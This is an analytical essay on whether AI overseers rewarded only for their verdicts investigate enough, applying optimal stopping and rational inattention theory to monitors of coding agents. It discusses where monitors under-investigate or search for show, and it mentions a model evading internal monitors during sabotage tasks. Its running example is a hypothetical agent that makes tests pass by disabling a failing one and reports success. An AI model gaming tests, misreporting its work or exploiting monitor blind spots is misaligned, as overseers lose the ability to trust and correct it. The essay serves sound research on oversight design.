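# Will AI overseers rewarded only for their verdicts investigate enough?

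## What an AI overseer is and what it is rewarded for

An AI overseer is an AI system that examines the work or conduct of another AI system and gives a verdict on it. Companies use overseers because AI agents now write more code and take more actions than people can review. Researchers call overseers judges when they grade answers, fact-checkers when they check factual claims, and monitors or auditing agents when they watch for misconduct. The principal is the person or organisation that relies on the verdict and bears the consequences when it is wrong.

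One example of an AI overseer is a monitor for a coding agent that a company has asked to repair a payment program with failing tests. The agent reports that all tests now pass. The monitor receives a record of the agent's messages and commands, but not the contents of every file it touched. It can also make tool calls to open files, rerun the tests or query the server's logs. At the end it must answer "flag", which sends the case to a person, or "clear". If the agent made the tests pass by switching off the one that failed, its final report would read just like an honest one, and the monitor would have to open the test file to see the difference.

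A simpler kind of judge could not open the file, because it only reads a text once and scores it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents this judge as a single function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under review, C is the background supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. The survey represents a judge that investigates as a loop. At each step t, the judge chooses an action based on what it knows so far, receives an observation and updates what it knows. At some step T, it stops and turns its findings into a verdict. The loop matters when x and C lack something the verdict depends on. This may be the state of something outside the text, such as a file or a database, or a fact the judge never learned, such as a current drug dosage.

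Code review gives some evidence that this access helps. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained and put into daily use. Reading only the changed lines is fastest but often misses how the change interacts with the rest of the program. A GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code. However, in the benchmark scores that You and colleagues collected, judges that used tools did not consistently outperform judges that only reasoned about the text. Those benchmarks mostly present fixed pairs of answers, where there is less for a tool to uncover.

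OpenAI also monitors its own agents for misconduct. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring covers all tool-using work by Astra models inside the company, including the models' written reasoning, and pages people who can stop a job. A parallel system for outside customers comes at "significant compute cost". The card also reports a reason not to rely on the written reasoning alone, which is that Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to during certain sabotage tasks.

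### How overseers choose tools and decide to stop

You et al. distinguish four ways in which existing judges choose their tools. Judges with fixed rules choose by the type of case, sending a mathematical claim to a solver and a factual one to a search engine. Evidence-triggered judges start from the text alone and call a tool only when support seems weak. Observation-guided judges use one result to choose the next step, such as opening a particular file after seeing an odd line in a log. Judges that use active probing create new evidence, for instance by writing a test and running it against a repaired program.

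*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) presents VAGEN, a judge of agents that operate computer programs through their screens. VAGEN first looks at the screenshots already in the record, which takes little effort, and escalates to interacting with the computer when they are ambiguous or incomplete. It often had to escalate, because the result of a finished task may be in a file or setting that no screenshot shows.

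Stopping rules vary just as much. Some judges in the survey stop once they have carried out a plan written in advance. Groups of judges that debate a case stop when they agree or when another round changes nobody's position. Evidence-seeking judges continue while any claim lacks support. You et al. warn that none of these signals amounts to calibrated confidence, which would match how often the judge is right. A debate can settle on a wrong answer, and a judge can find its evidence sufficient when it is not. For future work, You et al. suggest learned policies for stopping and choosing tools, which could be trained with reinforcement learning.

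### Outcome reward and process reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. One complete attempt, from first step to verdict, is called a rollout. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish scores for completing the task from scores for progress at single steps.

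An outcome reward depends only on the overseer's final verdict. For example, the overseer might earn 1 if its verdict matches the label (the answer the trainers hold to be correct) and 0 otherwise. Early search agents, which are models that learn to query a search engine before answering, had rewards of this type. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) names Search-R1 and ReSearch, whose training combined an exact-match test of the answer with a reward for correct format.

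GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, runs the same case several times and gives each run, or rollout, a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose it runs the payment case, where the correct verdict is "flag", eight times. In two rollouts the monitor opens the test file, finds the disabled test and flags. In three it reads only the closing report and flags because of the tone. In the other three it clears. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.625, so each correct rollout receives a credit of about +0.72 and each wrong one about −1.21. Judging by tone earns the same credit per rollout as opening the file, and it earns more in total because it happened in three rollouts rather than two.

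Over many cases, an overseer that checks the test file will reach more correct verdicts than one that relies on tone of voice, because the file is better evidence. An outcome reward therefore encourages investigation, but only through the higher rate of correct verdicts. The strength of that incentive depends on how often the overseer can be right without investigating. With only two possible verdicts, it can be right fairly often. If one case in a hundred is bad, an overseer that always answers "clear" collects 99 per cent of the available reward without a single tool call.

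Researchers who train search agents have run into the same problem. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for correctness gives equal credit to an answer from memory, an answer based on retrieved evidence, and an answer from memory after a needless search. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a reward of zero does not show whether the model remembered wrongly or misread what it found. Huang, Tang and colleagues had a language model check the reasoning of three earlier search agents, and in 11.1 to 16.0 per cent of cases it did not rest on the retrieved text. The rate fell to about 4 per cent with their own method, which makes the model declare its source and rewards answers that match it. These were small models answering factual questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about a monitor of coding agents, but the flaw in how credit is assigned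 does not depend on the size of the model or the subject of the question.

A process reward depends on the steps the model takes. It might be given for finding a relevant file or reducing uncertainty. In *OASES* (2026), the training method scores each stage of a search by how well the evidence gathered so far supports an answer to the original question, and rewards the improvement from one stage to the next. As Zhang and colleagues note, it is hard to tell which tool call in a long sequence contributed to the result, and a crude rule for rewarding steps can punish useful exploration or teach the model to collect the reward without doing the job.

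### What counts as enough

Whether an overseer investigates enough has to be judged by the principal's standard. Let p be the probability of a violation, given the evidence so far. If the overseer clears the case now, the principal's expected loss is p times the loss from a missed violation. If it flags the case, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. The better verdict has the smaller expected loss. Further evidence may lower that loss by changing the verdict, and the expected reduction is the value of information. The overseer has done enough when no further step or series of steps is worth more to the principal than the time and resources it uses.

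The same check can therefore be necessary in one case and wasteful in another. Rerunning a short test suite is worthwhile before a change to a payment system goes live, but hardly worthwhile when the change only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. A check has no value if none of its possible results would change the verdict.

OpenAI's code reviewer shows how much turns on the losses. Trębacz and colleagues want a finding to reach the programmer only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of verifying it and the expected damage from a false alarm. Their formula decides what to report, not how long to look, but the same quantities bear on both. In an experiment with different computing budgets, the reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs even on a small budget, and extra budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration. For a principal who minds only missed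 bugs, the small budget might come close to enough. OpenAI deliberately gave up some detection to keep developers' trust, so for its purposes the additional computing had more value. (The test used only bugs that people had already confirmed, and could not credit the reviewer with new ones.)

A count of tool calls cannot replace this standard, because an overseer that makes twenty calls may be thorough or may be failing to find what it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examines 366 questions on which some agents retrieved the decisive evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the others. Long searches were at least as much a result of failure as a cause of it.

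### Four failures of investigation

*Under-investigation* means gathering less evidence than the principal's costs and losses would justify. For example, the monitor under-investigates if it reads that all tests pass and clears the payment program without rerunning anything, even if its verdict is right. Some definitions in the research literature exclude such cases. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts under-search only when a step without retrieval leads to a wrong answer. This makes the rate easy to measure, but it excludes lucky guesses, which matter for oversight because an outcome reward cannot detect them.

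*Early stopping* is a form of under-investigation in which the overseer starts a search but stops while the next step is still worth taking. For example, the monitor opens one test file, finds nothing wrong, and clears the case without opening a second changed file. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a similar idea to grade search agents, checking whether the agent answered when the evidence should have led it to search again. It excludes cases where the agent already had enough evidence but reasoned badly from it, because more searching would not have helped.

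*Search for show* consists of tool calls that look like investigation but whose results don't affect the verdict. For example, the monitor reruns the tests and two fail, but it clears the case anyway because of the agent's report. A reader who sees only that the monitor ran the tests would be reassured. To detect this in search agents, Cheng and colleagues delete the retrieved text just before the final answer and check whether the answer changes. They leave the model's earlier reasoning in place, so evidence the model has already copied there can survive the deletion, and the test may understate how much the answer depended on the retrieved text.

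An unchanged verdict is weak evidence that an investigation was only for show. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that for DeepEyesV2, an agent that works with images, 52.3 per cent of the samples with tool calls were ones that a version without tools also answered correctly. In hindsight those calls changed nothing, but some may still have been worth making, because a check that confirms a verdict could have overturned it. A better test is whether the verdict would have changed if the evidence had pointed the other way.

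*Over-search* means continuing to search when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it. For example, the monitor finds the disabled test, which is ample reason to flag, but goes on to query a month of logs. Outcome rewards can also produce over-search, because a reward for correct answers does not penalise unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) describes a search agent trained from scratch on an outcome reward. During training, the share of its searches made after it already had sufficient evidence rose towards about 50 per cent.

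That result gives some reason to doubt that rewarding an overseer for its verdicts is enough to make it investigate too little. If tool calls carry no penalty, the labels are correct and training finds the best available policy, more evidence cannot lower the overseer's expected score, since it can always ignore what it finds. It remains to be settled whether the reward itself favours too little search or whether under-investigation requires some further cause.

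An overseer may investigate too little for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A penalty or limit on steps may be stricter than the principal's interests justify. Violations may be so rare that an overseer that clears everything loses almost no reward. The reward may count a missed sabotage and a false alarm as one error each, though the principal considers the missed sabotage far worse. The labels may come from people or models that did not look closely, so an overseer that finds what they missed is marked wrong. Or the reward may be sound but the overseer may fail to learn from it. If it almost never opens the test file during training, it has few chances to discover that opening it increases its reward.

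## Optimal stopping theory and when an overseer should stop

A verdict reward favours too little search if even the best possible overseer would search too little under it. Such an overseer knows how common violations are, reads its evidence correctly and always takes the course with the highest expected reward. Its problem is when to stop gathering evidence, which statisticians solved in the 1940s in the theory of optimal stopping. The theory lets us distinguish an overseer that has failed to learn from one that investigates too little because doing so earns the most reward, but it doesn't show whether training ever produces the best possible overseer.

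### Wald's problem

Suppose someone draws observations one at a time to find out which of two hypotheses produced them. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, this problem came to Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis at the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, and Abraham Wald solved it. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that does not fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the statistician calculates how probable the results so far are under each hypothesis, and stops once the ratio of the two probabilities passes an upper or lower limit. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

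Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) added costs in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. At each stage, their decision maker can stop and act, with a loss if the action is wrong, or take another observation at a cost. They gave explicit solutions for two actions and a cost proportional to the number of observations. An overseer with two verdicts and a fixed cost per tool call faces the same choice. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies this approach to querying language models one after another when errors, money and delay all matter.

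Suppose an overseer earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and each step costs it c. If p is its current probability that something is wrong, the best reward it can expect from here on is

V(p) = max{p, 1 − p, −c + E[V(p′)]}.

Flagging now gives an average reward of p, and clearing now gives 1 − p. Continuing leads to a new probability p′, which depends on what the step reveals, so the value of continuing is the average of V(p′) over the possible results, minus c. V appears on both sides of the equation because the overseer has the same three options after the step. One way to solve the equation is to assume the search must end after some number of steps, find the best verdict at that point, and work backwards to the start.

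The solution is a pair of thresholds. The overseer clears when p is below the lower one, flags when p is above the upper one, and keeps looking in between. Looking further gains little when p is close to 0 or 1, because a verdict is already very likely to be right. QuantEcon works through an example with a loss of 25 for either error and 1.25, one twentieth as much, for each observation. The decision maker continues while the probability is between 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated runs that started at 0.5, with the same hypothesis true in all of them, it took 2.82 observations on average and decided correctly 80 per cent of the time. When the loss per observation was doubled, it took fewer observations and made more mistakes. An overseer that earns 1 per right verdict should never look if each step subtracts 0.5 or more from its reward, however good its tools are.

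The equation does not include steps already taken. After ten steps the overseer has lost 10c whether it flags, clears or continues, so the loss gives it no reason to prefer any of these. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* contain an example in which each look either settles the question or reveals nothing. If the first look is worth taking, so is the eleventh after ten blanks, because a blank leaves the probability unchanged, and the best rule is therefore to continue until the answer appears. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, points out that the best final decision depends on the observations and not on the stopping rule. An overseer that ran out of turns should therefore give the same verdict as one that chose to stop with the same evidence.

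This holds only if the overseer knows how informative its steps are. Ten failed queries to a log server may mean that the server is down, which would make an eleventh query less useful than the first. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) studies people who choose between two items without knowing how much better one is than the other. After a long search with evenly balanced evidence, they should infer that the difference is small and become more willing to stop. The past then matters as evidence about what more searching can achieve. The paper also proves that any pattern of stopping is optimal for some schedule of costs over time. We therefore can't conclude from a record of when an overseer stops that it stops too early unless we also know what its steps cost.

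### A case with rare violations

Suppose 2 per cent of the cases an overseer examines contain a violation. The overseer can run several checks, each of which comes out positive in 80 per cent of cases with a violation and 5 per cent of clean cases. The checks' errors are independent. These numbers are illustrative, though some AI investigators have had detection rates close to 80 per cent.

Among 1,000 cases, 20 are violations and 980 are clean. One check on each gives 16 true positives and 49 false positives, so a positive result raises the probability of a violation to 16/65, or 0.246. An overseer that maximizes correct verdicts still clears a case after a positive result, because clearing it is right about three times out of four. It also clears the case after a negative result.

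| Results so far | Probability of a violation | Verdict more likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | Clear |
| One negative | 0.004 | Clear |
| One positive | 0.246 | Clear |
| One positive, one negative | 0.064 | Clear |
| Two positives | 0.839 | Flag |

A single check is therefore worth nothing to this overseer, even though a positive result makes a violation twelve times as likely. A 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave the general form of this result. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that each action is best over a range of beliefs, and that evidence has no value if it leaves the decision maker inside that range. Chade and Schlee (2000) conclude in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that if a little information is worth nothing and more is worth something, returns to information must increase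 over some range.

They do so here at the second check. Suppose the overseer checks every case once and checks again only after a positive. On average, 12.8 of the 16 violations that gave a first positive give a second, as do 2.45 of the 49 clean cases that gave one. If the overseer flags the cases with two positives, it gains 12.8 right verdicts per thousand cases and loses 2.45. The net gain is 0.0104 per case, and the plan takes 1.065 checks per case on average, so it is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.0097.

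An overseer that looks just one step ahead would never begin, because the first check has no value by itself. The first check is worth making because it may come back positive, and the second check is then worth 0.159. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this objection to rules that ignore the value of being able to continue. It applies the same kind of equation to an AI agent deciding when to escalate a problem. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) gives the correct condition for an agent that acquires tools in a fixed order. The agent should stop only if no later stopping point would be worth more.

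Allowing more checks raises the limit on c somewhat. A third check doesn't change it, but allowing up to four raises it to about 0.0123, and removing the maximum raises it to about 0.013. The extra checks help mainly when early results conflict or when two positives might both be false. All of this assumes the checks are independent. If the second check relies on the same misleading log as the first, it will tend to repeat the error, so a second positive is much weaker evidence.

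The type of evidence matters as well as its amount. Whitmeyer shows that the first bit of information has positive value if the decision maker can choose its form, for instance by accepting a small chance of learning a great deal. In this example, a check that detects only one violation in ten but never gives a false alarm, such as a search for one specific forbidden command, is worth 0.002 to the overseer, while the check that detects 80 per cent of violations is worth nothing on its own.

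*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) analyses a choice between two sources of evidence, each of which can prove only one of two possibilities. When the cost of looking is moderate, the best policy is to act at once if nearly certain and otherwise to look for proof against the likelier possibility. If none turns up, confidence in that possibility grows until it is high enough to stop. A monitor following this policy that thought a case was probably clean would look for a disabled test, and clear the case if it searched long enough without finding one. It would miss some violations, but stopping then would still be optimal given its cost of looking.

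The first check has zero value partly because the overseer is rewarded for a bare verdict. If the overseer instead reported a probability and lost the square of its error, one check would reduce its expected loss by 0.0036, because even moving the reported probability from 0.02 to 0.246 makes the report more accurate. A second check on every case would reduce the loss by a further 0.0072, so returns would still increase. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, identify conditions under which squared loss does give decreasing returns. They note that where returns do not decrease, a principal who cannot observe the search may be unable to design a payment that produces the right amount of searching.

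### When looking costs nothing

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower an ideal decision maker's expected reward, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out step by step. An overseer that decides now must choose one verdict for every result the check might have given. An overseer that checks first can choose the best verdict for each result separately. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the expected reward from verdict j in the event of result k, weighted by the probability of that result, then

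Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Checking first is strictly better than giving a verdict immediately, unless the same verdict is best whatever the result, in which case the two are equal. In the example with rare violations, allowing the overseer up to two free checks raises expected accuracy from 0.98 to 0.9904, and allowing unlimited free checks can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. A verdict reward without a cost per step therefore does not by itself favour under-investigation.

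Rewarding only the verdict does not always favour investigation either. If the overseer can make only one check, its expected reward is 0.98 whether it checks or not. Any step that cannot change the verdict, directly or through later steps, also leaves the expected reward unchanged. The overseer can therefore over-search, like the SAAS agent, without losing reward. But even a very small penalty for taking such a step makes skipping it strictly better. Experiments are needed to show what an overseer learns to do when the expected rewards are equal.

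The proof assumes, as Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge*, that observing something does not change it. His counterexample is a scene from a comic film in which a man who must keep a match dry lights it to check that it is dry. An overseer breaks this assumption if its test run overwrites logs it needs next, or if its question warns the agent under review. The proof also assumes that the decision maker knows it will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best action. Real overseers may not meet this assumption. A model that misreads long tool outputs, or believes a false explanation planted in a file, can reach worse verdicts after looking than before. Training on verdicts would then rightly discourage that model from looking, even if looking used no resources.

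### Where costs come from in training

A trainer may impose a cost per step without intending to, most directly through a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount from the reward for every token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. If the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens and a check takes a thousand tokens, then c is 0.01. That is above 0.0097, so an overseer that can make at most two checks does best to clear every case unread. The penalty is small beside the reward of 1 for a right verdict, but checking raises the expected reward, before the penalty, by only 0.0104.

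A turn limit adds no cost per step, but it removes the later steps that make earlier ones worthwhile. With a limit of one check, the overseer in the example has no reason to check even at zero cost. With a limit of two, checking is worthwhile at costs up to 0.0097, compared with about 0.013 when there is no limit. Fudenberg and colleagues note that even with a constant cost, the evidence needed to justify stopping falls as a deadline approaches. An overseer trained under a strict limit may learn a policy suited to that limit and keep following it in deployment, where it has more time.

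With a context limit, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, the downside of each step is less regular. Early calls may have no downside, while a call that returns a huge log file can push out earlier evidence or end the rollout before the overseer gives a verdict. The downside depends on how much room is left, so past steps matter in this case because they have used up space that later steps need.

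Some training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step before it. Che and Mierendorff treat discounting and a direct penalty as two separate ways in which delay can reduce the payoff. In the example, with a factor of 0.99, the plan with two checks is worth 0.9799, compared with 0.98 for clearing at once. Discounting reduces the reward more when the overseer already expects a high one, as it does where violations are rare and clearing everything is nearly always right. Basic GRPO does not discount rewards, because it gives every step in a rollout the same credit.

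Failed calls can have the same effect as discounting. Suppose one call in a hundred is malformed or times out, and the failure ends the rollout with no reward. Each call then lowers the expected reward by 1 per cent, or about 0.0098 when that reward is 0.98. A failure that only returns an error message lowers it much less. The loss may shrink as the model becomes better at using its tools, but by then it may have learned not to call them. Rational inattention theory adds the possibility that absorbing evidence takes effort even when obtaining it takes none.

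### Four gaps between the overseer and the principal

An overseer can stop at the point that maximizes its expected reward and still investigate too little for the principal. Its stopping problem may differ from the principal's in the penalty for each further step, the relative severity of the two kinds of error, the base rate, and the labels.

The principal and the overseer can have different costs per step, c. The principal pays for computing and delay, while the overseer loses whatever training deducts from its reward. Suppose a check costs the principal 50 cents and a wrong verdict of either kind costs $1,000. The principal's c is then 0.0005, and the plan with two checks saves about $9.80 per case after expenses. If a length penalty sets the overseer's c at 0.01, the overseer makes no checks and the principal loses that saving. The overseer's c can also be lower than the principal's.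 If the principal pays for an expensive simulation and training deducts nothing for it, the overseer has no reason to limit its use.

**Ratio of losses.** Now suppose that the principal loses 20 times as much from a missed violation as from a false alarm. If the loss from one false alarm is 1, clearing every case gives an average loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 per case. If the overseer runs one check per case and flags every positive, the average loss is 0.049 from false alarms plus 0.004 × 20 = 0.08 from misses, a total of 0.129. The check reduces the principal's average loss by 0.271, even though it was worth nothing to an overseer rewarded for accuracy.

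Higher stakes alone would not have this effect. If both kinds of error were 20 times as bad, a single check would still be worth nothing, because a case with one positive result would still be more likely to be clean. But if only a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the principal wants a flag whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 1/21, or 0.048, and a positive result raises it far above that. A single check has value once a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. It loses that value at a ratio of about 233, because the principal would then want a flag even after a negative result.

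The two also disagree about when a second check is useful. The overseer wants one after a positive, to find out whether a flag is justified. The principal would flag after one positive even if a second check came out negative, since the probability of a violation would still be 0.064. A second check is useful to the principal after a negative, because it may catch a violation that the first check missed. That check is worth about 0.019 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. An overseer rewarded for accuracy could therefore spend a larger budget on checks in the wrong cases.

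**Base rate in training and in use.** Trainers often have reason to include more violations than occur in practice, because a model learns little about violations it rarely sees. If half the training cases are violations, an overseer that guesses is right half the time, and one that makes a single check is right 87.5 per cent of the time. The check adds 0.375 to its expected reward, which outweighs most of the costs described above. A single check improves accuracy only when violations make up more than 1 in 17 cases, or 5.9 per cent.

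An overseer trained on such a mixture may learn to flag after one positive and keep doing so when only 2 per cent of cases are violations. Three quarters of its flags would then be false alarms, and its accuracy would be 94.7 per cent, lower than the 98 per cent it would get by clearing everything. Yet flagging after one positive suits the principal for whom a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the share of violations in training has much the same effect on verdicts as raising the penalty for a miss, so it can partly correct for a reward that treats both errors equally. In this example, an accuracy reward would match a ratio of 20 to 1 if 29 per cent of training cases were violations, while an even split corresponds to a ratio of 49 to 1. The match is exact for verdicts but only approximate for search, because the changed mixture also changes how often the overseer takes additional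 steps. The correction also fails if the overseer recognises that violations are rare in use and adjusts its prior, since it would then go back to clearing after a single positive.

Random errors in the labels make investigating less valuable without changing which verdict is best. If one label in ten is wrong, regardless of the case, the value of any investigation falls by a fifth, and so does the most effort it can justify. One-sided errors do more harm. Suppose the people who wrote the labels missed a fifth of the violations. The plan with two checks would then be worth 0.0052 instead of 0.0104, because the overseer would be marked wrong for flagging some real violations. If the labellers missed more than about 40 per cent, even two positives would not make "flag" the better-rewarded verdict.

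These figures assume that the missed violations were no harder for the overseer to detect than the others. But labellers and overseers may well rely on the same easy evidence. If the labels for the payment program came from someone who read only the coding agent's closing report, a monitor that reads the same report can predict the labels without opening a file. Free tool calls and a more suitable base rate would not help, because the training would still reward the monitor for agreeing with a labeller who did not check the files.

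## Rational inattention theory and how much an overseer should find out

In optimal stopping theory, the available checks are fixed, so the overseer in the example with rare violations could only decide how many to run. Real overseers can also choose what kind of check to run. A monitor can skim every file in the payment program or read one closely, and it can look for one particular trick or for anything unusual. Rational inattention theory, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 1998, describes a decision-maker who chooses what to learn as well as when to stop. The effort of learning depends on how much uncertainty it removes, however many steps that takes. The theory may therefore suit an overseer that can make tool calls without effort but has difficulty absorbing the results.

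### The cost of reducing uncertainty

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If p is the probability of a violation, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when the overseer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p is one half. At a base rate of 2 per cent it is 0.098. Investigating replaces p with a new probability p′, which depends on what the overseer finds. Sims's cost is

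λ × (H(p) − E[H(p′)]),

where E[H(p′)] is the average entropy that remains over all possible findings, and λ is the reward the overseer gives up for each unit of uncertainty it removes. The difference in brackets is called the mutual information between the findings and the truth.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, give a reason for measuring cost this way. If someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each at a fixed cost, the total cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. The argument comes from coding theory and, as Dean (2022) explains in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, concerns many repetitions of a problem handled together. This matters when violations are rare. If 2 per cent of cases are violations, the whole uncertainty about a case amounts to 0.14 of a question, which makes sense only if one question can cover several cases ("is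 anything wrong in this batch?"). An overseer that opens its cases one at a time can't spread a question across them.

Under this cost, Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy has a simple form:

P(i | v) = P(i) e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) e^(vⱼ/λ).

Here v is the true state of the case, described by the reward each action would earn, and vᵢ is the reward for action i. P(i | v) is the probability of choosing action i when the state is v, and P(i) is that probability across all cases. The sum runs over every action j. When λ is small, the choice depends mostly on the true rewards, but when λ is large, the decision-maker mostly does what looked best before it investigated. P(i) is part of the solution, so we have to work it out from λ and the prior.

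### The case of two verdicts

Suppose the overseer earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and violations make up less than half of its cases. Let a be the probability of a violation when it flags, and b the probability when it clears. One value for each verdict is enough, because an overseer that flagged under two different beliefs would have spent effort telling apart cases that it then treated the same way.

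Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, give the condition that fixes a and b. Take any one state, and divide the probability of that state at each verdict by e^(reward/λ), where the reward is what the verdict earns in that state. The result must be the same for both verdicts. For violations and for clean cases, this means

a / e^(1/λ) = b and 1 − a = (1 − b) / e^(1/λ).

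The solution is a = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)) and b = 1 − a. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a violation to the probability of none, the overseer flags at +1/λ and clears at −1/λ. Neither value depends on the base rate p, which affects only how often the overseer reaches each verdict. Since the beliefs must average to the base rate, the share of cases it flags is (p − b)/(a − b).

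If p is already at or below b, the overseer is sure enough to clear the case before it has looked at anything, and the best strategy is to learn nothing. That happens when

λ ≥ 1 / ln((1 − p)/p).

At a base rate of 2 per cent the limit is 0.257.

Now let λ be 0.2, a little below the limit. The overseer flags when the probability of a violation is 99.3 per cent and clears when it is 0.67 per cent. It flags about 1.35 per cent of all cases. Putting this into the choice formula, with e⁵ equal to 148.4, gives the share of violations that it flags:

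0.0135 × 148.4 / (0.0135 × 148.4 + 0.9865) ≈ 0.67.

So this overseer misses a third of the violations while behaving optimally. Removing all uncertainty would raise its accuracy by 0.02 at an information cost of 0.2 × 0.098 = 0.0196 per case, for a net gain of 0.0004. Its actual strategy raises accuracy by 0.0133 at a cost of 0.0116, for a net gain of 0.0017.

### Predictions for overseers

The model predicts that the overseer stops investigating altogether while violations still occur. The table shows the best strategy's results at different base rates when λ is 0.2.

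| Base rate | Violations flagged | Violations missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 93.9% | 6.1 |
| 5% | 87.2% | 6.4 |
| 2% | 67.0% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 5.0 |

Detection falls steeply once violations are rare and reaches zero at a base rate of 0.67 per cent. An overseer that detected nearly every violation when tested on an equal mix of violations and acceptable cases would clear everything unread once it had adapted to a base rate of 0.5 per cent. A trainer could not foresee this from the accuracy of its flags, which stays at 99.3 per cent until it stops flagging altogether. Detection is just as sensitive to λ. At a base rate of 2 per cent, it is 94 per cent when λ is 0.15, 10 per cent when λ is 0.25, and zero from 0.257 upwards.

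A missed violation is therefore weak evidence that the overseer lacked the skill to find it. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by it. If the reward for a right verdict doubled from 1 to 2, the overseer in the example would flag 99.8 per cent of violations with the same tools and ability. If we only see verdicts under a single reward, we can't tell whether an overseer is unable to see a violation or does not find it worth looking for. Gualdani and Sinha (2020) met a similar difficulty when they studied voters in the 2017 British general election in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*. Their conclusions about what voters wanted depended heavily on their assumptions about what voters knew.

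However, doubling the reward may do nothing in actual training. GRPO divides each rollout's credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so doubling a reward that depends only on the verdict leaves every credit unchanged. Doubling would matter only if the reward also penalized attention, for instance through a length penalty that wasn't doubled too.

Changing the relative weight of the two errors is more promising. At a base rate of 2 per cent, investigation stops being worthwhile for an overseer rewarded for accuracy once λ exceeds 0.257, so at a λ of 0.3 it never investigates. If a miss counts as two errors, the best strategy at the same λ flags 94 per cent of violations, with fewer than one false alarm per thousand cases. Counting a miss as 20 errors raises the limit on λ to about 13. The effect is larger than it was for checks with fixed error rates because here the overseer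 can also redesign its investigation to suit the new reward.

The model also predicts what a decision-maker will pay attention to. In an example by Matějka and McKay, a traveller chooses between a train of known speed and two buses that may be fast or slow. If exactly one of the buses must be fast, the traveller only tries to find out which one and ignores the train. If the buses are always equally fast, the traveller ignores one of them. Similarly, an overseer rewarded for "flag" or "clear" has no reason to find out which rule the agent broke, or how much damage it did, once it knows enough to flag. A principal who wants to know these things has to reward the overseer separately for finding them out.

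Giving an overseer another option can lead it to investigate when it otherwise would not. Matějka and McKay prove that adding a new action can raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose an overseer can either flag a case or refer it to a person, and referring always earns half the reward for a correct flag. If violations are rare enough, it refers every case without investigating. Now suppose it can also approve a case for immediate release, with a large gain if the case is clean and an equally large loss if it is not. It is now worth investigating a case before deciding whether to approve it, and the overseer will sometimes find a violation and flag it.

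### What links stopping problems to the cost of attention

Rational inattention leaves out the order of events. Its formula applies a single penalty to the overseer's distribution of beliefs and has no term for a first or second tool call. Two results connect this model with the step-by-step search that Wald studied.

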